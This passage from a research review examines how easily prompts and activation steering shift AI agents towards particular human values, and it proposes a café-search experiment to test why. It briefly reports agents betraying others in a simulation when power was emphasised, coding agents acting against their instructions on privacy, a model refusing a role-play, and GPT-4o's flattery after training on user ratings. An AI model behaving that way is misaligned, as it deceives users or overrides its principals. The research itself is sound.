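| Weakly steerable | Phi-4, Claude 4 Sonnet | Small shifts, especially downward |
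| Moderately steerable | Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss, Mistral 3.1 | Clear rises, moderate falls |
| Strongly steerable | Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4 | Large shifts both ways |

Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4, the two weakly steerable models, resisted in different ways. One prompt combined the charity question with a description of a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them. Claude declined to play the role, while Phi-4 played it but proposed splitting the money between the charity and the luxury. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept all the money. Across the experiment, Claude refused more than most models, and Phi-4 was among those that refused least on benevolence and universalism. Yet both models' responses barely changed when the prompt rejected those values, so counting refusals would miss much of the resistance.

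When three short texts that the user had supposedly written or agreed with replaced the description, the models kept roughly the same order, but the largest shifts shrank. Activation steering, tried on Qwen3, moved some values but gave only limited control.

All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so the groups may not describe their successors. Another weakness is that the judge, Gemma 3, is itself one of the strongly steerable models. The researchers chose it because its choice between two texts depended least on the order in which it saw them. Subtracting the unsteered score removes any constant bonus for its own style, but Gemma may still recognise a value better in its own writing. Gemma and four other tested models also helped to rank the texts that define the scale, but human evaluators agreed with the resulting order for 85% of pairs of texts.

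### Several values at once

Users hold many values, some of which conflict. Steering two similar values together roughly added their effects. When a prompt asked for one strongly and the other slightly, the answers reflected the two values in about that proportion.

Opposed values instead interfered with each other. When a prompt called for strongly rejecting both conformity and hedonism, one usually fell sharply while the other fell less or rose slightly. This fits Schwartz's circle, since people who reject others' expectations often put more weight on their own pleasure.

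When the prompt set five values, it strongly favoured one, slightly favoured two, slightly rejected one and strongly rejected one. The strongly favoured value dominated, and the rejected values mostly weakened without turning negative. For example, when universalism was at +2 and benevolence at −2, benevolence only moved towards neutral. When universalism was dominant, conformity could fall even if the prompt slightly favoured it. Similarly, GPT-4o sent its self-directed character to the gym almost regardless of the hedonism score.

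Profiles with less extreme values, built for 22 demographic groups from 5% of an opinion survey, helped three models predict each group's most common answers somewhat better than prompts that only named the group. Average accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4, and from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4. Phi-4 gained the most even though it was one of the hardest models to steer.

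The effect of a value statement also faded over long conversations. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 received an instruction to favour or reject benevolence only at the start of 100-turn conversations. Their answers drifted back towards neutral under both instructions, slightly faster when the instruction was to reject benevolence.

### Value personas on a questionnaire

Conformity does move in another experiment. *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models* (Hyland, Newsham and Prince) gave GPT-4o-mini 20 personas, one for and one against each of Schwartz's ten values. Each persona used three trait words, such as "freedom", "creativity" and "independence" for self-direction. The model completed a 57-item questionnaire 300 times per persona.

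All ten values rose and fell as intended, compared with a persona described only as "a neutral individual". Neighbouring values moved together here too. Personas that rejected stimulation or self-direction answered much like personas that favoured conformity or tradition.

Security was the exception when Hyland and colleagues compared the personas' answers with the median of people in 49 cultural groups. The persona that favoured security scored below the human median on the security of society, and the persona that rejected security scored above it on personal security. The comparison uses each value's score relative to the respondent's average, so it measures priorities rather than a tendency to rate every value highly.

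The study's test statistics grow with the consistency of a shift as well as its size, so they can't show which value moved furthest. The starting score also depends on the questionnaire's format. Without any value persona, GPT-4o-mini's average score for the security of society was 1.71 out of 5 when each question came in a separate prompt, 2.79 when all the questions came together, and 4.28 when they came one after another in a conversation. The lowest of these baselines leaves more than four times as much room to rise as the highest, so the same model could seem easy or hard to steer towards security depending on the format.

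### Unlikely combinations

The rest of the prompt also affects how far a value moves. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested seven older models with personas that combined a demographic group with an opinion. It calls a persona incongruous if members of the group are less likely than other people to hold the opinion in US survey data. One example is a liberal who supports more military spending.

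Each model wrote 50 statements per persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the stated opinion:

| Subject | Opinion fits the group | Opinion is unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The models were on average 9.7 percentage points less steerable toward opinions that are atypical of the persona's group, even though every prompt stated the opinion outright. When they failed, they sometimes wrote what a stereotypical member of the group would say. In the survey data, many people departed from the stereotype, and 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side.

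Unusual views can also arise without a mismatch between groups. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) gives the example of a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal out of concern for the stability of the power grid. If agents behave like the models in these experiments, a prompt that describes Sarah as a 24-year-old programmer who values tradition may work less well than one that says only that she values tradition.

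Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's own answers to the original survey questions predict which side it is easier to steer towards. The models were easier to steer towards the side they had chosen only 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

### Political asymmetry

Political views depend on combinations in the same way, and with them it is easier to distinguish a model's final position from how far it moved. Two studies used the Political Compass Test, in which a model agrees or disagrees with 62 propositions and receives an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian). Both scores run from −10 to 10, and models usually start on the left-libertarian side.

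*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) added either "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to 200,000 short descriptions of fictional people. In the three models with 70 billion parameters or more, the right-authoritarian label moved economic scores by 4.7 to 5.6 points and social scores by about 7. The left-libertarian label moved economic scores by only 0.9 to 1.8 points and social scores by 1.9 to 2.4.

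Three of the four smaller models moved to the right economically under the "left-libertarian" label. Qwen2.5-7B moved 2.8 points to the right, compared with 1.6 points under the "right-authoritarian" label. In the United States, "libertarian" often means a supporter of free markets, so these models may have reacted to that word more than to "left".

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested all four combinations on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 300 variations of the prompt in each condition. They counted how many answers pointed in the requested direction, where ignoring the content of the propositions would give 50%. The smallest model scored 50% throughout. These are the averages for the other seven, next to the share of answers that already pointed that way without a persona:

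| Persona | Economic answers | Without persona | Social answers | Without persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 70% | 62% | 79% | 63% |
| Libertarian right | 68% | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Authoritarian left | 74% | 62% | 48% | 37% |
| Authoritarian right | 62% | 38% | 67% | 37% |

Debevc and colleagues single out the authoritarian-left persona as failing to move most models in the authoritarian direction, because the share of authoritarian answers on social questions stayed just below 50%. That share was still 11 points above the models' own baseline. The libertarian-right persona had less effect, leaving the share of libertarian answers unchanged at 63%.

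The effect of a word also depended on the word it was paired with. "Authoritarian" raised the share of authoritarian answers by about 30 points when paired with "right" but by 11 when paired with "left". "Libertarian" raised the share of libertarian answers by 16 points when paired with "left" but had no effect when paired with "right". This resembles the penalty for incongruous personas, though the study did not measure how common each combination is among people. Personas that lean on only one axis would help separate the effects of the two words, and *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) uses such personas at three levels of intensity.

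The test may also misclassify some answers. Gemma 3, playing the authoritarian left, rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. The test scores this answer as libertarian, but many authoritarian socialists would have given it. Only 0.04% of the explanations for social answers were explicit refusals, so the models were answering in the role, even if their answers did not score in the expected direction.

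The personas had less effect when the same models had to identify hate speech than when they answered the questionnaire. Changing the persona shifted their estimates only modestly, and the size of the model and the target of the speech mattered more. Classifying messages is closer than a political quiz to the work people give agents, though it doesn't involve acting with tools.

### Comparing the evidence

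The experiments in this and earlier sections measured different things, so their results need to stand side by side before we compare values:

| Value | Study | Text or action | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | *VALUEFLOW* | Text | Hardly moves, but falls when the prompt rejects its parts |
| Conformity | Hyland and colleagues | Questionnaire | Rises and falls |
| Conformity | Gebreegziabher and colleagues | Actions on websites | Already present, as agents favour high ratings |
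| Tradition | Hyland and colleagues | Questionnaire | Rises and falls |
| Tradition | Gebreegziabher and colleagues | Actions on websites | Guides some runs but not others |
| Security | *VALUEFLOW* | Text | Starts high and mostly falls |
| Security | Hyland and colleagues | Questionnaire | Rises and falls, but can stay below the human median |
| Security | Saebo and colleagues | Actions in code | Two of three models return to it under pressure |
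| Hedonism | *VALUEFLOW* | Text | Rises but resists lowering |
| Hedonism | Value-conflict study | Text | Ninth or tenth place to first |
| Power | Value-conflict study | Text | Ninth or tenth place to first |
| Power | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Actions in a simulation | Betrayal increases and decreases with it |
| Privacy | Han and colleagues | Choice from a list | Low when models choose freely |
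| Privacy | Saebo and colleagues | Actions in code | Two of three models return to it under pressure |
| Authoritarian views | Debevc and colleagues | Multiple choice | Rise by 30 points with "right", 11 with "left" |

The results on conformity seem to conflict partly because its starting level differed. Web agents filtered for high ratings even when the prompt didn't mention conformity, and the written answers in *VALUEFLOW* supported conformity even when the prompt rejected it. In both cases conformity started high, so an instruction had little room to raise it. GPT-4o-mini's questionnaire scores for conformity were near the middle, so they could move either way.

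A high level of conformity can depend on the harness, the software around the model. In Agent-ValueBench, which ranks the values in agents' behaviour, changing the harness moved conformity from seventh to second place in one model. A change of harness may therefore move a value that a sentence in the prompt does not, although a large jump in rank can come from a small change in score.

Privacy ranks at or near the bottom for all 14 models in Agent-ValueBench, yet two of the three coding agents came to protect it against their instructions, mainly after comments in the code argued for it. The low rank shows what agents do when nobody mentions privacy, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

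The studies disagree about security partly because they use different comparisons. *VALUEFLOW* places answers on a scale of texts, where the models' default support for security is high. Hyland and colleagues compare the model's priorities with those of people, who tend to rank security higher than the model does. Both findings can be right, since a model may approve of security in nearly every answer and still put other values first.

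No ranking of values by steerability holds across these settings. Even within one study, the order can reverse depending on the measure. In the political experiment, the libertarian-left persona ranked first for social answers in the requested direction, but the authoritarian-right persona moved furthest from the baseline. A ranking therefore applies only to a given model, wording, measure and kind of task.

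Two narrower patterns have better support. Values that a model already expresses strongly can't rise much, such as security in *VALUEFLOW* and universalism in the value-conflict scenarios. Values are also harder to steer when the prompt pairs them with traits or views that rarely accompany them. The evidence for both patterns comes from text and multiple-choice answers, so we don't know whether they hold when agents use tools.

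None of these studies steered the same models towards the same values in both writing and tool use. Researchers could do this by asking each model to answer a question about cafés in writing and to carry out a café search, with and without each value statement. Every search would need to include an option that suits each value.

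## Why values differ in how easily they steer

A value can seem hard to steer for several reasons. It may start so high that it has little room to rise, or training may have made it resistant to change. The agent may not know which action serves the value. A prompt that promotes it may also shift competing values, and the scoring may miss a real change. These explanations often predict the same result, so most existing findings fit more than one of them.

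### Equal pushes from different starting points

Suppose a value statement has the same force for every value, but the agent already acts on some values more often than others. The gains in percentage points would still differ, because a share can't rise above 100%. To define "the same force", we can use log-odds. If the agent picks the option that fits the value with probability $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. An even chance has log-odds of 0. Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 7.4, wherever the agent starts:

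| Share without the statement | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Share with the statement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.9 | −0.9 | 28% | 23 points |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 95% | 2.9 | 4.9 | 99% | 4 points |

This push raises a value most when it starts at 27%, where the gain is 46 points. A push of −2 reverses the pattern, lowering a value at 95% to 72% but a value at 5% by only 4 points. So a value that rises a little and falls a lot may be responding equally to both instructions.

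One theory of prompting gives a reason to expect pushes to add up in log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as if it had a degree of belief that some concept, such as a psychopathic persona, applies to the conversation. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a belief after seeing evidence are the log-odds beforehand plus a term for the strength of the evidence. Their full formula is

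$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the starting point, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, $\gamma$ is the weight given to the examples, and $\alpha$ is how quickly the effect of additional examples shrinks. The last term covers activation steering, where $m$ is the strength of the added direction and $a$ is its effect per unit of strength.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that matched a persona, varied the strength of activation steering, and measured the probability that the model's next answer would also match. The five main personas included psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The formula's predictions had a 0.98 correlation with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit the formula.

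The formula also gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not. Without activation steering, this is

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a persona that starts at −3 needs 9 examples and one that starts at −6 needs 36. A persona can therefore seem impossible to steer as many examples are added, then quickly become dominant.

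Treating a value statement as a fixed addition to the log-odds is an extrapolation, because a value statement is not a list of examples. Bigelow and colleagues also chose mostly personas that they expected to go from rare to nearly certain within 128 examples, which favours a smooth curve. In the formula, $\gamma$ can differ between concepts as well as the starting point $b$, so headroom may not be the only reason some values steer more easily than others.

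The political personas used by Debevc and colleagues provide a rough check on the role of headroom. On social questions, the "authoritarian right" persona shifted responses towards authoritarian answers by about 1.2 in log-odds, while "authoritarian left" shifted them by about 0.5. Both shifts started from the same baseline, so headroom can't explain the difference.

Conformity is another problem for this explanation. In *VALUEFLOW*, it had plenty of room to fall, as security did, but it barely fell.

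Shifts were about as large on questions related to a value as on unrelated ones, but this finding is harder to interpret. Unsteered answers leaned one way on the related questions and stayed near neutral on the others. Headroom therefore predicts smaller rises where the answers already leaned towards the value, but larger falls could offset the smaller rises in the overall figure.

To isolate the effect of headroom, experimenters would have to vary the starting point of a single value. In a café search, they could move the family café closer or farther away until the agent chose it 20%, 50% or 80% of the time with no value stated in the prompt. If adding the line about tradition then raised the log-odds by the same amount each time, the differences in how much the choice rate rose would be due to the starting points.

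### Resistance from training

Training can make a value hard to steer in different ways that look similar in the model's behaviour. It may lower the model's baseline tendency to act on the value, in which case a strong enough prompt still works. It may make the model give less weight to certain instructions. Or it may teach the model to refuse, which blocks the behaviour however strong the prompt is.

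The persona experiments suggest that a low starting point is often the main obstacle to steering. Post-training normally suppresses statements of moral nihilism, but with many examples in the prompt, Llama's answers matched the persona nearly every time. In these cases, training and headroom are hardly separate explanations, because training made the starting point so low.

Unlike the effect of a low starting point, refusals should mostly occur in one direction. *VALUEFLOW* found that refusals became more common as prompts asked models to reject a value more strongly, and stayed fairly rare when prompts asked models to support one. But refusals don't explain much of the difference in steerability, since gpt-oss refused comparatively often and was still moderately steerable. Most models also refused less when the prompt used the user's supposed writings instead of a description, yet their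 largest shifts became smaller.

One-sided resistance also extends beyond the values that developers would want to protect. It makes sense that training would make human rights hard to lower, but it is less obvious why it would do the same for hedonism. The coding agents that drifted back towards security fit the training explanation better, since developers do train for security.

A test of this explanation should begin with tasks in which the unprompted agent chooses each side half the time. The value then has equal room to rise and fall, so if a statement in its favour shifts the agent's choices and a statement against it doesn't, headroom can't explain the difference. Repeating the test on the same model before post-training would show whether that training introduced the difference. Models at that stage follow instructions poorly, so experimenters would have to convey the value through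 examples.

### Price tags and family cafés

An agent can act on frugality by comparing prices that the page already displays, but it has to infer from indirect signs which options are traditional. If tradition steers less reliably because of this missing cue, and not because of the value itself, then a label such as "family-run since 1950" should help the agent act on tradition, as a discount badge helps it act on frugality.

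Some earlier results suggest that a value steers more easily when the prompt says specifically what it involves. Players in the ultimatum game began to act on their assigned selfishness once the prompt explained what it meant for the payoffs. In *VALUEFLOW*, conformity fell once the prompt rejected its two parts by name. But the same method made little difference for benevolence, and for humility it worked less well than the direct prompt.

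Psychologists make a similar point about people. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a value trait, how important a value is to someone in general, from a value state, how important it is to them at a given moment. Someone who cares a lot about benevolence doesn't act on it all day, but is quick to notice when a friend needs help.

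The acts that researchers use to measure values often come with a clear cue. One act for tradition is celebrating a religious holiday, and one for following rules is paying the full fare when you could get away without paying. The calendar and the ticket gate remind people that the value is relevant. An agent searching for somewhere to work with a laptop has no such cue, so it has to remember by itself that tradition matters.

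It would be too simple to conclude that concrete targets are always easier. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used activation steering to push three small models towards 150 concepts, which they sorted by how abstract they were. The least abstract concerned the form of the text, such as emojis or capital letters. The middle group concerned moves in a conversation, such as asking a clarifying question, and the most abstract concerned personas and topics. A response counted as a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. These are the success rates for one of the two steering methods, averaged over many strengths:

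| Model | Form of the text | Conversational moves | Personas and topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9% | 21% | 20% |

The most concrete group of concepts did worst in every model. Fan and colleagues left out cases where the unsteered response already showed the concept, so those cases don't explain the differences. Some concepts may still have started closer to success than others. The averages also include steering strengths that were too weak to have any effect or so strong that the text became incoherent, and the range that worked was much narrower for some concepts than for others.

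Prompting could easily give the opposite order, since most models will write in capital letters if you ask them to. "Concrete" can also describe either the model's own output, as with capital letters, or the options it chooses from, as with price. Of these two features, only price helps an agent decide what to buy.

Missing cues can't be the whole explanation either. The small models in the robot study could often identify which action served the named value but chose another. Experimenters could measure how much cues contribute by keeping the café and the prompt the same and changing only whether the café's age appears in the search results, its description, or a customer's review.

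### Neighbours and opposites

A prompt for tradition is likely to also raise conformity and lower stimulation, because of where the three values sit on Schwartz's circle. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, looked for this circle in the internal states of language models. They used a version with 20 values and collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral about it. In their simplest method, the direction for each value is the average difference in internal states between the two kinds of answer.

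If 20 values are evenly spaced around a circle, each step is 18 degrees. The similarity between the directions of two values $k$ steps apart should then be

$$\cos(18^\circ\times k)$$

This comes to 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. In Qwen3.5-9B before instruction training, the rank correlation between this pattern and the measured similarities was 0.46 for the simplest method and 0.51 for one that first separates the internal states into narrower features. Instruction training reduced these figures to 0.24 and 0.33, so the circle is only faintly visible in the kind of model that people use as an agent.

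The researchers then steered models towards one value at a time and checked how often the models picked answers expressing each of the other 19. Methods whose directions matched the circle tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. Other methods, which search directly for a direction that produces the right answers, raised the target value by similar amounts but affected the others less predictably. In Qwen3.5-9B, one such method raised the target by 9.6 percentage points and the method that best matched the circle raised it by 10, so measuring only the target value would have missed their different effects on the other values.

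In a perfectly regular circle, every value has the same number of neighbours and opposites, so any difference in how easily values steer has to come from what the other options express. Suppose a statement in the prompt adds 2 to the appeal of tradition, adds 1.5 to conformity and subtracts 1.5 from stimulation, all in log-odds. Without the statement, an agent chooses equally often between a family café (tradition) and the most popular café in town (conformity). With it, the net push towards the family café is only 0.5, and the agent picks that café 62% of the time. If the alternative is an experimental café that opened last week (stimulation), and the agent again starts at even odds, the net push is 3.5 and the agent picks the family café 97% of the time.

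This might explain why conformity barely moved in one study and moved readily in another. It would also explain why models that strongly favour benevolence and universalism are hard to steer towards power in scenarios where those values compete with it. But *Steering Geometry* tested activation steering, using a choice between two written answers, one of which was neutral and did not express a competing value.

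Abootorabi and colleagues also had to allow for two differences between values that are unrelated to the circle. Steering towards some values strongly affects the whole set, and some values improve almost regardless of the direction of steering. The researchers subtracted both effects to see the relations between values more clearly. Studies that compare the steerability of values should also measure the second effect, because if a value rises whichever value the prompt names, the rise doesn't show that the value is easy to steer.

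An experiment to test how relations between values affect steering would keep the stated value and its matching option fixed and change only the alternative. If a prompt that states tradition easily steers an agent away from a novel option but, from the same starting point, has difficulty steering it away from a popular one, then tradition's apparent steerability depends partly on the alternative.

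### What a judge can recognise

Most scores for written answers come from a second model acting as a judge. If the judge detects talk of pleasure more reliably than it detects modesty, hedonism will look more steerable than humility even if the answers changed by the same amount.

Judges are inconsistent enough for this to matter. In *VALUEFLOW*, the highest and lowest ratings that different models gave the same text were 7.1 points apart on average, on a scale 20 points wide. Ranking texts instead of rating them cut this gap to 2.8. Rewording the judge's instructions changed the ratings by 3.6 points and the rankings by 2.3. Averaging over hundreds of answers removes much of this noise, but it wouldn't remove a consistent tendency to overlook one value.

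The ranking method also limits how high a score can go. An answer that beats every text the judge compares it with scores no higher than the strongest of those texts. A value can therefore appear to have reached its limit because the comparison set contains no stronger texts.

Sometimes the right score is unclear. In the charity question, Qwen3 played a person who rejects the welfare of those close to them, but it gave up its luxury and donated. It explained that its values required it to act against the interests of the people it cared about. The donation looks kind but the reason is spiteful, so the score depends on which the judge gives more weight. Claude's refusal of the same role is also hard to score. It said the role could normalise harmful attitudes towards loved ones, which a judge might well read as strong support for benevolence.

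Recording choices removes the need for a judge, but someone still has to decide which value each choice serves. Skimina and colleagues describe acts that some people perform for values on one side of the circle and others for values on the opposite side. Going to the café everyone is talking about could express conformity or a taste for novelty. If the agent chooses it for one reason in half the runs and for the other reason in the rest, a table of choices will show no effect of either value.

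Researchers can test judges on texts for which people have agreed how strongly each one supports a value. If a judge detects a small difference in support for hedonism but misses an equally small one for humility, part of the gap in steerability comes from the judge. This comparison requires people to match strengths across values, which is difficult because *VALUEFLOW* gives each value a separate scale.

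### Why some values predict what people do

Values also differ in how well they predict human behaviour. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reports three studies comparing people's values with common acts that express them. Some values had strong links with behaviour and others had almost none. These differences can be compared with how important people consider each value. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) found a similar order of importance in representative samples from 13 nations, among teachers in 56 and among students in 54.

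| Value | Usual importance | Link with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Low | Strong |
| Tradition | Low | Strong |
| Power | Low | Moderate |
| Hedonism | Middle | Moderate |
| Self-direction | High | Moderate |
| Universalism | High | Moderate |
| Security | Middle | Marginal |
| Conformity | Middle | Marginal |
| Achievement | Middle | Marginal |
| Benevolence | High | Marginal |

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain much of why some values predict behavior better than others. Most people keep promises to friends because others expect it, whether or not benevolence is especially important to them. If nearly everyone does something, knowing a person's values won't help much to predict whether they do it. Few people feel pressure to go skydiving, so those who do it are mostly people who want excitement.

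Importance alone doesn't explain the order of the values in the table. The two values with the strongest links are among the least important and benevolence is among the most important, which is consistent with a version of the headroom explanation. But security, conformity and achievement, which are in the middle for importance, have weaker links than universalism and self-direction, which people rank higher.

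The same value can also be linked more strongly to behaviour in some people than in others. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, argue that the link is stronger among people who consider the value very important. If agents followed a similar pattern, "strongly values tradition" in a prompt would have more than twice the effect of "slightly values tradition".

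Training and standing instructions may affect agents as norms affect people. An agent that has learned to keep passwords out of code will do so whether or not the prompt mentions security, so the prompt adds little. If the human pattern carried over fully, security, conformity, achievement and benevolence would be hard to steer, and stimulation and tradition would be easy. In *VALUEFLOW*, conformity was hard to steer, as expected, but benevolence moved across a wide range in the same experiment. Tradition guided only some of the web agents' searches, although it should be one of the easiest values to steer.

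The poor match makes sense because Bardi and Schwartz compared people who already held different values, while steering experiments assign a value and look for a change. A person who values tradition usually has a family, holidays and habits that help them act on that value, whereas Sarah's agent has only one sentence stating it. The explanation by norms may still apply to agents even if the ranking doesn't. Experimenters could test this by telling some agents that the company expects every agent to choose the safest option, then checking whether a statement that the user values security changes those agents' choices less than it changes other agents' choices.

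### One experiment for several explanations

Researchers could use one café search task to test most of these explanations at once, varying the value, the starting point and the visibility of cues. Frugality, tradition, conformity and stimulation suit the task. People would first agree on which café on the list best fits each value, so that no judge model has to score the choices.

The experimenters would adjust that café's distance until the unprompted agent chose it 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. In half the runs, a label in the search results would show the relevant fact, such as a low price, a long family history, popularity with locals or an unusual new menu. In the other half, the agent would have to open and read the café's page to find it. The experimenters would hide prices from the search results in those runs too, to remove frugality's usual advantage. The prompt would state the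 value, reject it or leave it out.

That makes 72 conditions, or 14,400 searches per model at 200 searches each. For each value, starting point and type of cue, the outcome is the change in log-odds:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the share of searches that end at the right café without a value statement and $p_1$ is the share with one. The starting points stop at 80% because a push of 2 from 95% would leave only one or two misses in 200 searches, too few for a reliable estimate.

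| If this explains the differences | The results should look like this |
|---|---|
| Starting points | $\Delta$ is about the same for every value and starting point |
| Training | From 50%, stating a value and rejecting it have effects of different sizes |
| Visible cues | $\Delta$ is larger with a label, and the values differ less from each other |
| Relations among values | $\Delta$ changes when the competing cafés express a different value |
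| Measurement | A judge's scores for the agent's explanations differ between values, but the choices don't |

The last two rows need small additions. For relations, the experimenters would repeat the tradition searches with either popular or experimental cafés as the main competition. For measurement, they would have a judge score the agent's written explanations, then compare those scores with its choices.

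Several of these patterns could appear at once. Labels might help tradition a great deal and conformity hardly at all, which would mean that tradition lacked a cue and that something else was limiting conformity. Using distance to set the starting points is a weakness, because an agent may treat a long walk as a reason to ignore the user's values and not just as a drawback to weigh against them. Repeating some of the searches while adjusting the café's position on the page instead of its distance would show whether the results depend on using distance.

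## How steerable agents should be

Even if the café experiment found that labels remove most of the difference between frugality and tradition, someone would still have to decide whether AI companies should remove the rest, and whether they should also make agents easier to steer towards power. Some people want all users to be able to steer an agent equally well, whatever their values. Others want agents to resist being prompted towards certain values, since an agent that adopts any value it reads about will also adopt harmful ones.

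### Equal access to steering

Miehling and colleagues think AI systems should be able to represent many individuals and groups instead of one average human preference, and they see steerable models as one way to do this. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls this idea steerable pluralism.

Agents should serve users equally well whatever their values. Web agents already favour low prices, so a frugal user gets a suitable purchase without mentioning price. Sarah, who values tradition, has to say so and may still get a café picked by star rating. If both users pay the same subscription, Sarah gets worse service for her money.

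The frugal default can be justified before Sarah states her value, because most shoppers probably do want to pay less. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the company's public rules for its models, describes defaults as a "best guess" for people who haven't stated a preference. That doesn't justify a weaker response to her value once she has stated it.

"Equally well" could mean equal gains or equal results. The hypothetical shopping agent has baselines of 80% for frugality and 10% for tradition. If stating either value in the prompt added 10 points, frugal users would get a fitting choice 90% of the time and traditional users 20%. To reach the same 90%, stating tradition would have to add 80 points. Users care about what they get, so equal results are the better goal, at least on tasks where a suitable option exists.

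But a company could achieve strict equality by making its agent worse at finding bargains, which would help nobody. A minimum standard avoids this problem. For example, a company could promise that any permitted value, once stated, will guide at least 80% of the choices in which a suitable option exists.

### Harmful values and harmful actions

Some evidence supports the worry about harmful values, such as the rise in betrayals when prompts in the simulated community emphasised power. Training probably can't make a model fully resistant to such prompts, though. Miehling and colleagues cite a theorem by Wolf and colleagues (2023), which assumes that language models perform Bayesian inference. If they do, then for any behaviour the model already shows, some prompt can amplify it, although the theorem gives no method for finding that prompt. A company that wants to prevent a behaviour therefore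 also needs safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring.

Companies can also prohibit actions instead of values. A person who values power may want a promotion, a seat on the town council or a colleague's password. An agent that resisted power as a value would fail this person in all three cases, though only the password is a problem. People who want power for harmless purposes are as entitled to equal access as Sarah is.

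OpenAI mostly takes this approach. Its strictest rules mainly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophes or physical harm, break laws, or undermine the order of authority among instructions. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to write it without demanding an ethical justification.

Harmless values such as frugality can lead to prohibited actions too. In one of OpenAI's examples, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user wants a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

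Limits on actions can miss harm that builds up slowly. An agent that values domination might choose the slightly harsher option in each of 100 negotiations with suppliers without breaking any of its rules. So people who agree on which actions to prohibit can still disagree about whether a model should also resist being steered toward some values.

### Published rules on what users can change

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), and has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the limits, operators steer within them, and users steer within what operators allow, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Operators, which OpenAI calls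 "developers", are businesses that build products on the model.

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Only OpenAI | No help with making a bomb |
| User-level default | Operators and users, by explicit instruction | Objectivity |
| Guideline | Operators and users, even implicitly | Tone |

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the October text with the previous version and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged, except that OpenAI moved the rule about controlling the side effects of an agent's actions from the hard rules to the user-level defaults. Thezvi regrets the move, although it may make little difference in practice.

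Two of OpenAI's examples show how much a statement about the user should affect the model's response. In one, a user who once said they were a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give both sides' arguments unless the user explicitly asks for a partisan view. In the other, the model compares job offers for someone who earlier said they wanted predictable hours. Infobae reports that the model may use that priority if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. By the same logic, Sarah's love of tradition should affect which café the agent picks but not how it summarises the reviews.

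OpenAI defers to users so much to avoid giving itself too much power. If it trained its models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone who uses the models.

Anthropic guides its Claude models with a written constitution. The blogger thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. Operators can look up in a rulebook whether a user may override a default. A model that relies on character has to judge more cases itself, which may help in situations nobody foresaw but makes its limits harder to predict. But OpenAI also expects its models to use judgement when they don't fully understand what people want.

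Models don't always follow the published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, which the Model Spec at the time discouraged. OpenAI traced the problem to changes that included training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such training can teach a model to say what users like to hear at the expense of what they value.

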